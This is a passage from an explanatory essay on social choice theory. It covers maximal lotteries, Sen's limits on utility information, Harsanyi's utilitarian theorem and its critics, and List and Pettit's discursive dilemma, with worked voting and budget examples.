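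The political scientist Gerry Mackie made the longest reply in *Democracy Defended*. According to its publisher, Cambridge University Press, he argues that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter morally. He also examines the historical cases that Riker and others put forward, including Riker's claim that the American Civil War resulted from manipulation of the issues, and rejects almost all of them. Mackie also denies that rationality requires independence of irrelevant alternatives.

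In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding thinks that we need independence to interpret and predict what groups choose. The revised Borda count above supports him on interpretation, because someone who knew only that the nine people's Borda totals put A above B could not infer that most of them, or even the same people as before, prefer A to B. Dowding also calls Mackie's attack on the empirical claims powerful, but finds Mackie less convincing on why Riker might be wrong theoretically.

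Scholars disagree about how much this view depends on the preferences people actually have. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* argues that Riker treats a hypothetical possibility as if it were reality. *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* argues that the theorem would matter for claims about the people's will even if majority cycles never occurred. One reason to think so is that a theory that bases the legitimacy of laws on the people's will should define that will for any preferences people might come to have, not only for those they have had so far.

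This is a good objection to the idea that every set of ballots contains one popular will that the right rule would uncover, but it does not make the results meaningless. On the fourteen ballots, majorities prefer C to each of the other options, and nine people rank A last. The ballots therefore show that it is misleading to call A the people's choice because it won under plurality. Riker also overstates the argument about manipulation. In the fifteen-person example, one person's lie changed the winner from Z to X, which were a point apart. No lie by one person could have elected W or Y, so a result that may be manipulated still gives some information about what people prefer.

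### Drawing a ballot at random

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assume that the ballots alone determine the outcome. A fixed rule can also use chance, provided that it specifies the probabilities. The simplest rule of this kind is *random dictatorship*, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. On the nine original ballots, A wins with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9.

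A voter cannot gain by lying under this rule. If someone else's ballot is drawn, hers makes no difference, and if her own is drawn, she gets her favourite only if she named it. The rule is also fairer than its name suggests, since every voter has the same chance of deciding.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over unilateral and duple schemes. A scheme is *strategyproof* if nobody can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, whatever utilities underlie her true ranking. It is *unilateral* if only one person can affect the outcome, and *duple* if only two fixed options can win.

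Random dictatorship is a lottery over unilateral schemes. A lottery over duple schemes might draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. On the nine ballots, B would win two of the three possible votes and C the other, so B, the Condorcet winner, would be elected with probability 2/3. But this scheme can elect an option even when everyone prefers another. In the council's choice between four options, the expensive park would win if the draw paired it with the garage, although every councillor prefers the cheap park.

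Random dictatorships are the only strategyproof schemes that never choose an option everyone ranks below another. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) attributes this corollary of Gibbard's result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The corollary assumes that people's rankings contain no ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that once ties are allowed, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategyproof, even in a much weaker sense of strategyproof.

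Random dictatorship sacrifices compromise. On the nine ballots, it is most likely to elect A, which five people rank last, and least likely to elect B, which beats both rivals. If 99 people out of 100 wanted the same thing, the other person would still get her way one time in a hundred. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's result rules out any strategyproof scheme that always elects the Condorcet winner.

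### Maximal lotteries

*Maximal lotteries*, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984, use chance more sparingly. They come from a zero-sum game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option wins the majority vote between the two collects the margin of victory from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is always to name it, so the rule elects it with certainty. If there is a cycle, any fixed choice would lose to some other option, so the best strategy is to choose at random, and the probabilities it uses are the maximal lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and according to Brandl and colleagues a computer can find it efficiently by linear programming.

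*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates choose between four budget proposals. A beats B by 70 votes to 30, a margin of 40. B beats C and C beats A, each by 55 to 45, a margin of 10. The fourth proposal, D, loses to both A and C by a margin of 80. The winner is drawn by a lottery that must not lose on average against any proposal. D gets zero probability in this lottery, and the other three get probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. Because A, B and C form a cycle, the lottery must break even against each of them.

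- Against A, it loses 40 when it picks B and gains 10 when it picks C, so 10*c* = 40*b*.
- Against B, it gains 40 when it picks A and loses 10 when it picks C, so 40*a* = 10*c*.
- Against C, it loses 10 when it picks A and gains 10 when it picks B, so 10*b* = 10*a*.

So *a* and *b* are equal and *c* is four times as large. Since the three add up to one, A and B each get 1/6 and C gets 2/3. The lottery beats D by 65 on average. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and naming B is risky when A beats B so heavily. In the council's original cycle of park, garage and school, all the margins are equal, so each option gets 1/3, which is the same as drawing lots.

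Brandl and Brandt proved that this method also offers a way around Arrow's theorem. If lotteries count as outcomes and the group's preferences need not be transitive, then independence and the Pareto principle allow exactly one rule that treats everyone alike, and it ranks the maximal lotteries highest. The group still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but it prefers no other lottery over these options to the maximal one, which is enough to choose an outcome.

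The result depends on how people compare lotteries. Brandl and Brandt assume that someone prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the option they like better, however much better they like it. If people instead maximise expected utility, Arrow's problem applies again unless each person only sorts the options into good and bad, in which case approval voting is the rule that works.

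Maximal lotteries also resist some attempts to rig an election. Under the Borda count, a councillor could make the cheap park win by nominating an expensive one. Under maximal lotteries, the cheap park, the garage and the school would each keep their chance of 1/3, because every councillor ranks the two parks next to each other. Maximal lotteries ignore such near-copies, and they also keep any result on which two separate electorates agree when those electorates merge. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that no rule without chance can always do both.

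A new option that is not a near-copy can still help an old one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with the same structure as the council's choice. Between the park and the garage alone, the park wins by two to one. Adding the school creates the cycle and raises the garage's chance of winning from 0 to 1/3, so a councillor who wants the garage has a reason to nominate the school.

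Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof either. Suppose that three people rank A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, B, A. B beats both other options and wins with certainty. If the first person falsely reports A, C, B, then C beats B, the majorities form a cycle and each option has a 1/3 chance of winning. She gains from this if she thinks A is much better than B and C is only slightly worse than B. Brandl and colleagues say that nobody can manipulate the rule when there is a Condorcet winner. This holds if people judge lotteries only by which is more likely to give the better outcome, but not if they also care how much better it is.

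Brandl and colleagues expect a lottery to be highly controversial in a presidential election but much easier to accept when coworkers choose a place for lunch every day, since luck evens out over many decisions. A draw may be unnecessary when the thing being decided can be divided. The delegates could treat the probabilities as shares and adopt a budget that is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, which gives 30 per cent to health and about 18 per cent to the military. This assumes that the proposals can sensibly be mixed, as many budgets can, but a decision on whether to build a bridge cannot be split this way.

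### What the theorems prove

Arrow's theorem shows that every ranking rule without a dictator breaks one of his other conditions on at least one combination of ballots. It does not show that this happens on most combinations of ballots, or on any that a group will actually cast. Arrow later said that he had proved only that every system can sometimes work badly. Pairwise majority gives a complete and consistent ranking on the nine ballots, and no theorem gives a reason to reject it there.

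The theorems do not show that all rules are equally bad either. Brandt and Brandl list eleven known paradoxes of voting, such as electing an option that loses to every other or making someone worse off for having voted. Three of them can occur under the Borda count, four under the Schulze method, five under plurality, and seven each under instant runoff and the two-round runoff. These counts are not enough to decide which rule is best, since some paradoxes are worse than others and some hardly ever happen. But a group has good reason to avoid plurality if it dislikes electing an option that most people rank last, or the Borda count if it wants a majority's first choice always to win.

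The theorems do make it harder to justify a result to those who lost. With two options, one can tell them that majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions. With more options, as on the fourteen ballots, the supporters of each losing option may be able to name a respectable rule under which it would have won. They still have a reason to accept the result if the group chose its rule for reasons they share, before anyone knew whom it would favour.

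## The view that utilities should be added up

Suppose that the nine people who ranked A, B and C also score the options from 0 to 10, and that a point means the same for all of them. Everyone gives 10 to their first choice and 0 to their last. The four people who rank the options A, B, C give B a 9, and the other five give their second choice a 2. B then has 62 points, A has 40 and C has 34. If the four give B a 1 instead, B drops to 30 and A comes first. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that receives only rankings must give the same result in both.

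The economist Amartya Sen and others concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings contain too little information for a good collective choice. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces Arrow's framing of the problem to logical positivism, a philosophy that dismissed claims as meaningless unless observation could test them. According to Pearce, positivism led Arrow to insist on independence of irrelevant alternatives and most economists to see the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

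The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rankings are easier to defend as the input to an election than as the input to a planner's comparison of policies. A voter who knows that the system will add up scores can exaggerate hers, whereas a health official can investigate how much each policy would help different people.

### What the numbers mean

Measuring a table in inches instead of centimetres changes the number but not the length. In 1970 Sen applied the same idea to utilities. He started with a number for each person's utility from each option and specified which changes to those numbers preserve the information in them. A rule must give the same result before and after any such change, so fewer rules remain as more changes are allowed.

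| Assumption | Harmless changes | Rules it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps each person's order, different for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Cardinal without comparison | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, both different for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Comparable units | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number, and adding a constant that may differ between people | Highest total utility |
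| Comparable levels | Any change that keeps the order, the same for everyone | Highest utility for the worst-off person |

The last two rules need different information. Suppose option X gives Ann 10 and Bob 3, while Y gives Ann 5 and Bob 4. X has the higher total, 13 to 9, but the worst-off person does better under Y.

If only units are comparable, adding 20 to both of Bob's numbers is harmless. X still has the higher total by four points, but Ann becomes the worse off under both options. She does better under X, so the worst-off rule switches from Y to X and fails Sen's test. If only levels are comparable, lowering Ann's 10 to 5.5 is harmless because it is still the highest of the four numbers. The worst-off rule still picks Y, but the totals are now 8.5 for X and 9 for Y, so the highest-total rule switches from X to Y and fails the test.

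The worst-off rule is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied his to resources such as income rather than welfare. If both units and levels are comparable, a group can either add up utilities or use the worst-off rule. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that these are more or less the only choices if the rule must meet certain conditions. Besides versions of Arrow's conditions, they required that the rule treat people alike, ignore people who are indifferent between all the options, and not always give the person who will be best off whichever option is chosen his way. Every rule that meets these conditions either ranks options by total utility, except perhaps when totals are equal, or favours the worst-off person and breaks ties in favour of the next worst-off.

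### Why strength of preference is not enough

Sen proved the result in the second row of the table. If nobody can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's, a rule that takes into account how strongly each person prefers A to B does no better than one that uses only rankings.

Suppose someone rates A at 10 and B at 9. Multiplying her numbers by 10 and subtracting 90 leaves A at 10 but moves B to 0. If utilities can't be compared between people, the new numbers carry the same information as the old ones, so the rule must rank A and B as it did before. Her numbers for other options change too, but under independence the rule can't use them when it compares A with B. The same kind of change can turn any two numbers that put A above B into any other two that do. The rule can therefore use only who prefers A to B, which rankings already show, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

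The gap in a person's utility between two options is large or small only relative to another gap. Independence rules out using that person's gaps between other options, and using someone else's gap requires an interpersonal comparison. One could score each person's best option as 1 and their worst as 0, but then nominating a terrible new option could change how the existing ones compare.

### Harsanyi's theorem

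The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He accepted the critics' rejection of the old idea that welfare is a sum of quantities people can measure and compare by intuition, and based his argument on choices between lotteries instead.

If someone prefers A to B and B to C, we can set her utility at 1 for A and 0 for C. Her utility for B is then the probability *p* at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with probability *p* and C otherwise. If her preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, she ranks every lottery by its *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The axioms require her preferences to be complete and transitive, and to have no sudden jumps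 as probabilities change. The *independence axiom*, which is different from Arrow's independence condition, also requires that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises, given here in the form that most later authors use.

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the expected-utility axioms.
- The collective ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
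- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

The group therefore ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with a positive weight for each person. In 1955 Harsanyi assumed only that the group is indifferent between two lotteries when everyone is, which allows zero or negative weights.

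In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, who are sharing fruit. Both like bananas best, with a utility of 1, and coconuts least, with a utility of 0. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. They then find *x*, the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry.

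A coin toss could assign the fruit in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. So each is indifferent between the two tosses, and by the third premise the group is too. The first toss has an expected utility of *x*/2 for the group, so the second must too. Therefore *x* is the group's utility for Ann's apple with Bob's coconut plus its utility for Ann's coconut with Bob's strawberry.

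When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group has to follow Ann's preferences. She is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. So if *w* is the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, its utility for giving her an apple and him a coconut is *wa*. Likewise, if *v* is its utility for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut, its utility for giving him a strawberry and her a coconut is *vs*. Therefore *x* = *wa* + *vs*, which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

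### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights *w* and *v*. They must add up to 1, because the group's utility is 1 when both people get bananas, but they could be 0.5 each, or 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. A group using the second pair would heavily favour Ann and still meet all three premises. Measuring Ann's utility in different units from Bob's can hide the weights, but it doesn't make the weights equal. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, but accepts that he has established at most a weighted sum.

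Harsanyi's second argument is about an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes. If she is rational, she will prefer whatever gives the highest average utility. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this requires no additional ethical postulates. The observer has no reason to be partial, like a group that chooses its rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. But she has to compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry, which is the kind of interpersonal comparison Arrow thought meaningless. Harsanyi replied that a rational and impartial person must act "as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility", even when the facts do not determine them. This may be true, but two impartial people could act on different comparisons, and a fixed rule needs one set of numbers.

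### Ranking like one person

A program without preferences of its own can easily multiply each person's utility by a weight, add the results and pick the option with the highest total. But Harsanyi's argument for this formula assumes that the collective ranking obeys the same axioms as a rational individual's. Buchanan's objection to Arrow seems to apply more strongly to Harsanyi, since Arrow required only that a group's ranking be complete and transitive, while Harsanyi also required it to treat risk as a rational individual would.

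Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, like Greaves, read the collective ranking as a judgment of what is better overall. The axioms then apply to the judgments that someone makes about society, not to society as if it were a person. This answers Buchanan if one outcome can be better than another overall, which people who disagree about what to build on a vacant lot may doubt. The axioms may also be unnecessary, since *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* presents a later utilitarian theorem that assumes none of them and allows some goods to be incomparable.

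The premises can also conflict when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a lawsuit against each other. If they settle, each has a utility of 5. If they go to court, the winner gets 8 and the loser 0. Each is 80 per cent sure of winning, so each expects 6.4 from going to court and prefers that to settling. Under the third premise, the group should therefore prefer the lawsuit, although the total will fall from 10 to 8 whoever wins. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems hold for risk, where everyone uses the same probabilities, but do not extend to uncertainty, where people may have different ones.

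### The coin toss

The most famous objection to Harsanyi's second premise comes from the economist Peter Diamond. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967) considers two people and one indivisible good, such as a donated kidney. Ann and Bob need it equally, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Adding up utilities gives the same result, since the total expected utility is 1 in every case. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. It also gives Bob a reason to accept the result if he loses, which he would not have if the kidney were just given to Ann.

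Harsanyi replied that society needs to be at least as rational as its members, and that deliberately randomising would lead to absurd policies. Another difficulty is that if tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to Ann, the group seems to have a reason to toss again after the coin comes up for Ann. A supporter of the toss can answer that getting a kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one, so the group has no reason for a second toss. This answer also saves the independence axiom, but the system would then need information about how much people value each way of reaching a decision, as well as the result.

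Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, side with Diamond and give up the independence axiom for the group. They require that when two options are equally good for the group but people disagree about which is better, tossing a coin between them is better than either. They also require that a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second be as good as the reverse. Together with Harsanyi's other premises, these conditions lead to a formula that may include squares and products of expected utilities. One such formula adds Ann's expected utility, Bob's expected utility and their product. Giving the kidney to Ann scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, while the toss scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1¼. A program could apply this formula as easily as the sum, so a concern for fair chances does not require judgment in each case.

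### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Even with equal weights, Harsanyi's sum might not be a sum of welfare. Sen and later the economist John Weymark objected that utilities derived from lotteries reflect the risks people would take, which need not match how well off they are. Someone with a utility of 0.9 for B may find B almost as good as A, or she may think B is only halfway between A and C but dislike gambling.

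Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with utilities that are the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, the sum is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Adding up such utilities favours people who are worse off, which utilitarianism does not do. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports giving priority to the worse off if it is right to be cautious about risks to one's own well-being, and supports utilitarianism only if one should be neutral about them.

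Harsanyi answered that Sen would still be maximising a sum of these utilities and only refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves says that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point but was right not to, because the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity before modern decision theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat her comparison with a box "twice the size" of another, which could have sides twice as long or twice the volume. If "well-being" was ambiguous in the same way, Harsanyi was free to measure it by preferences between lotteries, and the dispute is only about words.

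The choice of measure still affects who gets what, though Greaves may be right about the word. Suppose that Ann and Bob both think a compromise is halfway between their best and worst options. Ann's utility for the compromise is 0.9 because she dislikes gambling, while Bob's is 0.3 because he enjoys gambling. A rule that adds up these numbers will count compromising as a small loss for Ann and a large one for Bob, so it will tend to choose options where Ann compromises. She could reasonably object that her dislike of gambling should not count against her in a decision that involves no gamble.

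### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining that does not need comparable units of utility. Each person's gain is her utility from an agreement minus her utility without one, and the solution picks the agreement with the highest product of gains. Suppose that Ann and Bob can divide £100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't, and that each gets one unit of utility from every pound. The product is highest when each gets £50. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. If the utilities were added instead, every division would be equally good at first, but after the change the whole £100 would go to Bob.

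This method avoids Sen's result because each person's utility without an agreement gives her scale a fixed zero. Nobody can then turn a 10 and a 9 into a 10 and a 0, so the ratio between the two numbers is meaningful. But the outcome depends on where the zero is. If Ann would have £40 without an agreement and Bob nothing, the product is highest when Ann gets £70 of the £100. Whoever decides what happens without an agreement can therefore influence the outcome, much as whoever chooses the weights can under Harsanyi's formula.

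The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends a more general rule that maximises a weighted geometric average of people's expected utilities. With equal weights, it picks the same options as Nash's product, because the average is just a root of that product (the square root for two people, the cube root for three). Giving the kidney to either person for certain scores zero, since the other's utility is zero. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of ½, so the product is ¼, and the rule ranks the toss above both of its possible results. This violates the independence axiom, which Garrabrant rejects.

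In his main example, a married couple are deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. He may also get a job in California, which he would love and she would like about as much as Boston. Suppose her utilities are 2 for Atlanta and 1 for each of the other places, and his are 1 for Atlanta, 3 for Boston and 10 for California. Without California, they choose Boston, because the product of their utilities is 3 for Boston and 2 for Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of the job. If they plan to fall back on Atlanta, their expected utilities are 1.2 and 8.2, with a product of 9.84. If they plan to fall back on Boston, the product is only 8.6. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference.

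Defenders of the axiom warn that such a couple could lose money for nothing. If the job falls through, someone could charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta back to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they would keep to the plan they made when California was still possible. The husband accepts Atlanta in return for having had a good chance of getting what he wanted most. But he has to live there because of a job he never got, so this is a weaker reason than the one Buchanan gave to outvoted minorities, who can expect to win some later votes.

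The product also protects people from being left with nothing. The pseudonymous writer lorxus, in *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, calls geometric averaging "an ironclad defense against the very worst of the tyranny of the majority", because one person's expected utility of zero makes the whole product zero. But this protection can greatly reduce total utility. If one option gives nine people a utility of 10 and a tenth person 0, while another gives all ten people 0.1, the second option has the higher product.

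A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the product is only a mechanism for reaching decisions and does not describe what a group prefers. A mechanism can have good reasons to depart from the axioms, such as encouraging honest reports or working with limited information. But if a group has preferences in the sense that a rational person does, and respects the unanimous preferences of its members, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it must rank options by a weighted sum of their utilities. Buchanan could accept this reply, since he thought that a society has no preferences of its own. The reply counts against the product only if a group's decisions must be consistent with one another in the way a rational person's are.

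## The view that consistency requires a reasoning agent

Some groups need their decisions to be consistent with one another, although Buchanan thought a society's decisions need not be. A court must give reasons that support its verdict, and a governing party must fund everything it has promised. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that such a group cannot rely on a majority vote on each question to keep its decisions consistent, or on any rule that shares certain features with majority voting. Pettit concluded that the members usually have to reason about what the group has already decided, much as a person reasons about her own beliefs.

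### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take their main example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. All three judges accept this doctrine, but they disagree about the case.

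| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Judges 1 and 3 find a valid contract, and Judges 2 and 3 find a breach. Only Judge 3 finds both, and the other two say he isn't liable. Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because a different pair of judges makes up the majority on each question.

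Lawyers call this the *doctrinal paradox*. List and Pettit prefer the term *discursive dilemma*, because the problem can arise in any group that discusses connected questions. The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the contract and the breach and then applies the doctrine.

The case resembles Condorcet's cycle, in which consistent individuals also produce contradictory majorities. List and Pettit (2004) show that one can treat a ranking as a set of judgments such as "A is better than B". Turning judgments into a ranking is harder, because a judge's answers show which set of answers she thinks correct but not how she would rank the sets she rejects.

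### The theorem

List and Pettit ask whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the problem. The rule must turn each person's yes-or-no judgments into group judgments that are *complete* (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts any proposition on its list that follows from those it has accepted). The rule must also meet three conditions.

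- *Universal domain*: as in May's and Arrow's theorems, except that each person's own judgments must be complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: as in May's theorem, it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets all three conditions always gives complete, consistent and deductively closed results. This holds for any group of two or more people whose list includes two separate propositions, along with the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true.

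The example of the three judges proves it for a group of three. Two of them accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there was not both a valid contract and a breach". By anonymity and systematicity, the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which implies that there was a valid contract, a proposition it did not accept.

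The argument also works for larger odd groups if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both propositions and one who rejects both, because each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims. An even group can split equally over whether both propositions are true, and the rule must then accept both answers or neither.

Groups can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. They can give up universal domain if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the middle person is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as hers. This closely resembles Black's result about options on a line. A group can also give up anonymity and let one person settle all conflicts, as company directors often do.

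A third option is to give up completeness. Suppose the court treats contract, breach and liability as three propositions and accepts an answer only if more than two thirds of the judges give it. Fewer than a third then disagree with each accepted answer, so at least one judge agrees with all the accepted answers, and those answers can't contradict one another. But a court of three would need unanimity, and in this case it would reach no verdict.

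Systematicity looks like the easiest condition to drop. List and Pettit call it demanding. The law already treats liability differently from contract and breach, since it defines liability in terms of the other two, and an aggregation rule could also treat them differently.

### Pettit's robot and the straw vote

In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), Pettit drew a conclusion about agency from the theorem. He compared groups with a simple robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. The robot needs to register where the cylinders are and act accordingly, but it need not check whether its information is consistent, because its designers have taken care of that. If they did so well, the robot is rational within its small world without reasoning.

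Human beings are also rational partly by design, but they can reason about their beliefs too. Someone who believes two things can ask whether a third follows, and if she finds the third incredible, she can reconsider the first two. Pettit argued that a group has to reason in this way. By the theorem, no rule can build the group's view of each question from the members' views of that question alone and always keep the results consistent. The members therefore need feedback about what the group has already accepted and must be willing to let it affect what the group accepts next.

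List and Pettit give an example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has three equal wings, and everyone agrees that keeping both promises would require cuts elsewhere. The first wing wants lower taxes but neither more defence spending nor cuts elsewhere. The second wants more defence spending but neither lower taxes nor cuts elsewhere, and the third wants all three. The pattern of opinion is the same as in the court example, but the party makes its decisions over nine months.

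Under Pettit's *straw-vote procedure*, the party first holds a provisional vote on the cuts, and two wings reject them. Someone then checks this result against the record and reports that it conflicts with the two promises. The members discuss which of the three judgments to reconsider, choose one and vote on it again. If they choose the defence promise, and enough members of the second wing now think it costs too much, the party drops the promise and its position becomes consistent. If the vote has the same result as before, the procedure starts again.

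The procedure lets the party change its mind for a reason, but it may never end. If nobody changes her mind, each new vote repeats an old one. Even the choice of what to reconsider can produce a cycle. Suppose the first wing would most like to drop the defence promise, then to make cuts, then to drop the tax promise. The second would most like to drop the tax promise, then to drop the defence promise, then to make cuts. The third would most like to make cuts, then to drop the tax promise, then to drop the defence promise. Each way of restoring consistency then loses to another by two wings to one. The straw-vote procedure depends on discussion to break such deadlocks, and a party that has to publish a budget might need a fixed rule as a fallback.

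### Fixed rules that keep a group consistent

*Premise-based voting* is a fixed rule that gives up systematicity. The group votes on the premises and adopts the conclusion that follows from the results. A court that used it would find the defendant liable and could defend its verdict with reasons that each had majority support.

Premise-based voting can lead to conclusions that nobody accepts. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the sacrifice. Each employee rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one. The rule therefore commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

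The group also has to agree on which propositions are premises. They must be logically independent, or the votes on them could contradict one another, but more than one set of propositions can meet that condition. One employee may reason correctly from her views on danger, effectiveness and cost to a decision about whether to make the sacrifice. Another may be surer that the sacrifice is wrong than of any of the three premises, and correctly conclude that one of them must be false.

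Under a *sequential priority* rule, the group votes on questions in a fixed order. When earlier decisions imply an answer to a later question, the group adopts that answer without a vote, so its position depends on the order of the questions.

| Order of the questions | The party's position |
|---|---|
| Taxes, defence, cuts | Lower taxes, more defence spending, cuts elsewhere |
| Taxes, cuts, defence | Lower taxes, no more defence spending, no cuts |
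| Defence, cuts, taxes | More defence spending, no lower taxes, no cuts |

Each position is consistent, and each overrules a two-to-one majority of the party's wings on the last question. Whoever sets the order can choose which majority is overruled, as in the council's votes on the vacant lot. If the order depends on events instead, the party has to keep its January promise even if by September it has good reason to think the promise was a mistake. This is a strong argument for the straw vote, which lets the party reopen any of the three questions.

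*Distance-based* rules don't depend on the order. They choose the consistent set of answers that overrules the fewest individual answers. Suppose four judges on a court of nine answer like Judge 1, three like Judge 2 and two like Judge 3. The majorities are then six to three for a valid contract, five to four for a breach, and seven to two against liability.

| Consistent set of answers | Individual answers overruled, out of 27 |
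|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 14 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 10 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 12 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 13 |

The court finds a contract but no breach, so the defendant is not liable. This overrules only the narrow majority that found a breach. Premise-based voting would have held him liable, although seven of the nine judges thought he was not.

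With the original three judges, however, the first three sets of answers overrule four answers each, so the rule returns a tie. The result also depends on how the court divides up the questions. If the court splits breach into two questions, and each judge gives the same answer to both, then finding a contract but no breach overrules six answers, while the other two tied results overrule five. That finding drops out of the tie even though no judge has changed her mind. The search can also be long, since twenty independent premises allow about a million consistent combinations.

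### Whether a consistency check is reasoning

These rules show that a non-agentic system can keep a group's judgments consistent. They can also use feedback in a limited sense. A lookup table could take the party's earlier decisions as input along with the new votes, give the position that a sequential or distance-based rule requires, and still be non-agentic. A program that only checks for contradictions and reports them to the chair does even less. Reasoning in Pettit's sense involves asking whether one's results are consistent in order to correct them. Neither system does this, because the programmers decided in advance how it would handle consistency, as the robot's designers did.

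The programmers can't build in a connection that nobody has noticed. The doctrine about contracts is on the judges' list from the start. But the link between taxes, defence and other spending depends on facts about the budget, and a party that made its promises in January and June may not have thought about it. A consistency check cannot find the conflict until somebody enters the link. Groups that face new questions every month therefore need people who look for such connections. Pettit's argument is strong for these groups, but much weaker for a court that applies the same doctrine to every contract case.

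A fixed rule also gives up judgments without regard to their merits, for example by dropping the latest one or the one with the narrowest majority. The party could have good reason to accept this if its members had agreed on the method beforehand and thought that arguing over each conflict would be worse than an occasional bad choice. Somebody still has to reason about which method to adopt, but they can do that once, before the votes.

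### Honest votes and group minds

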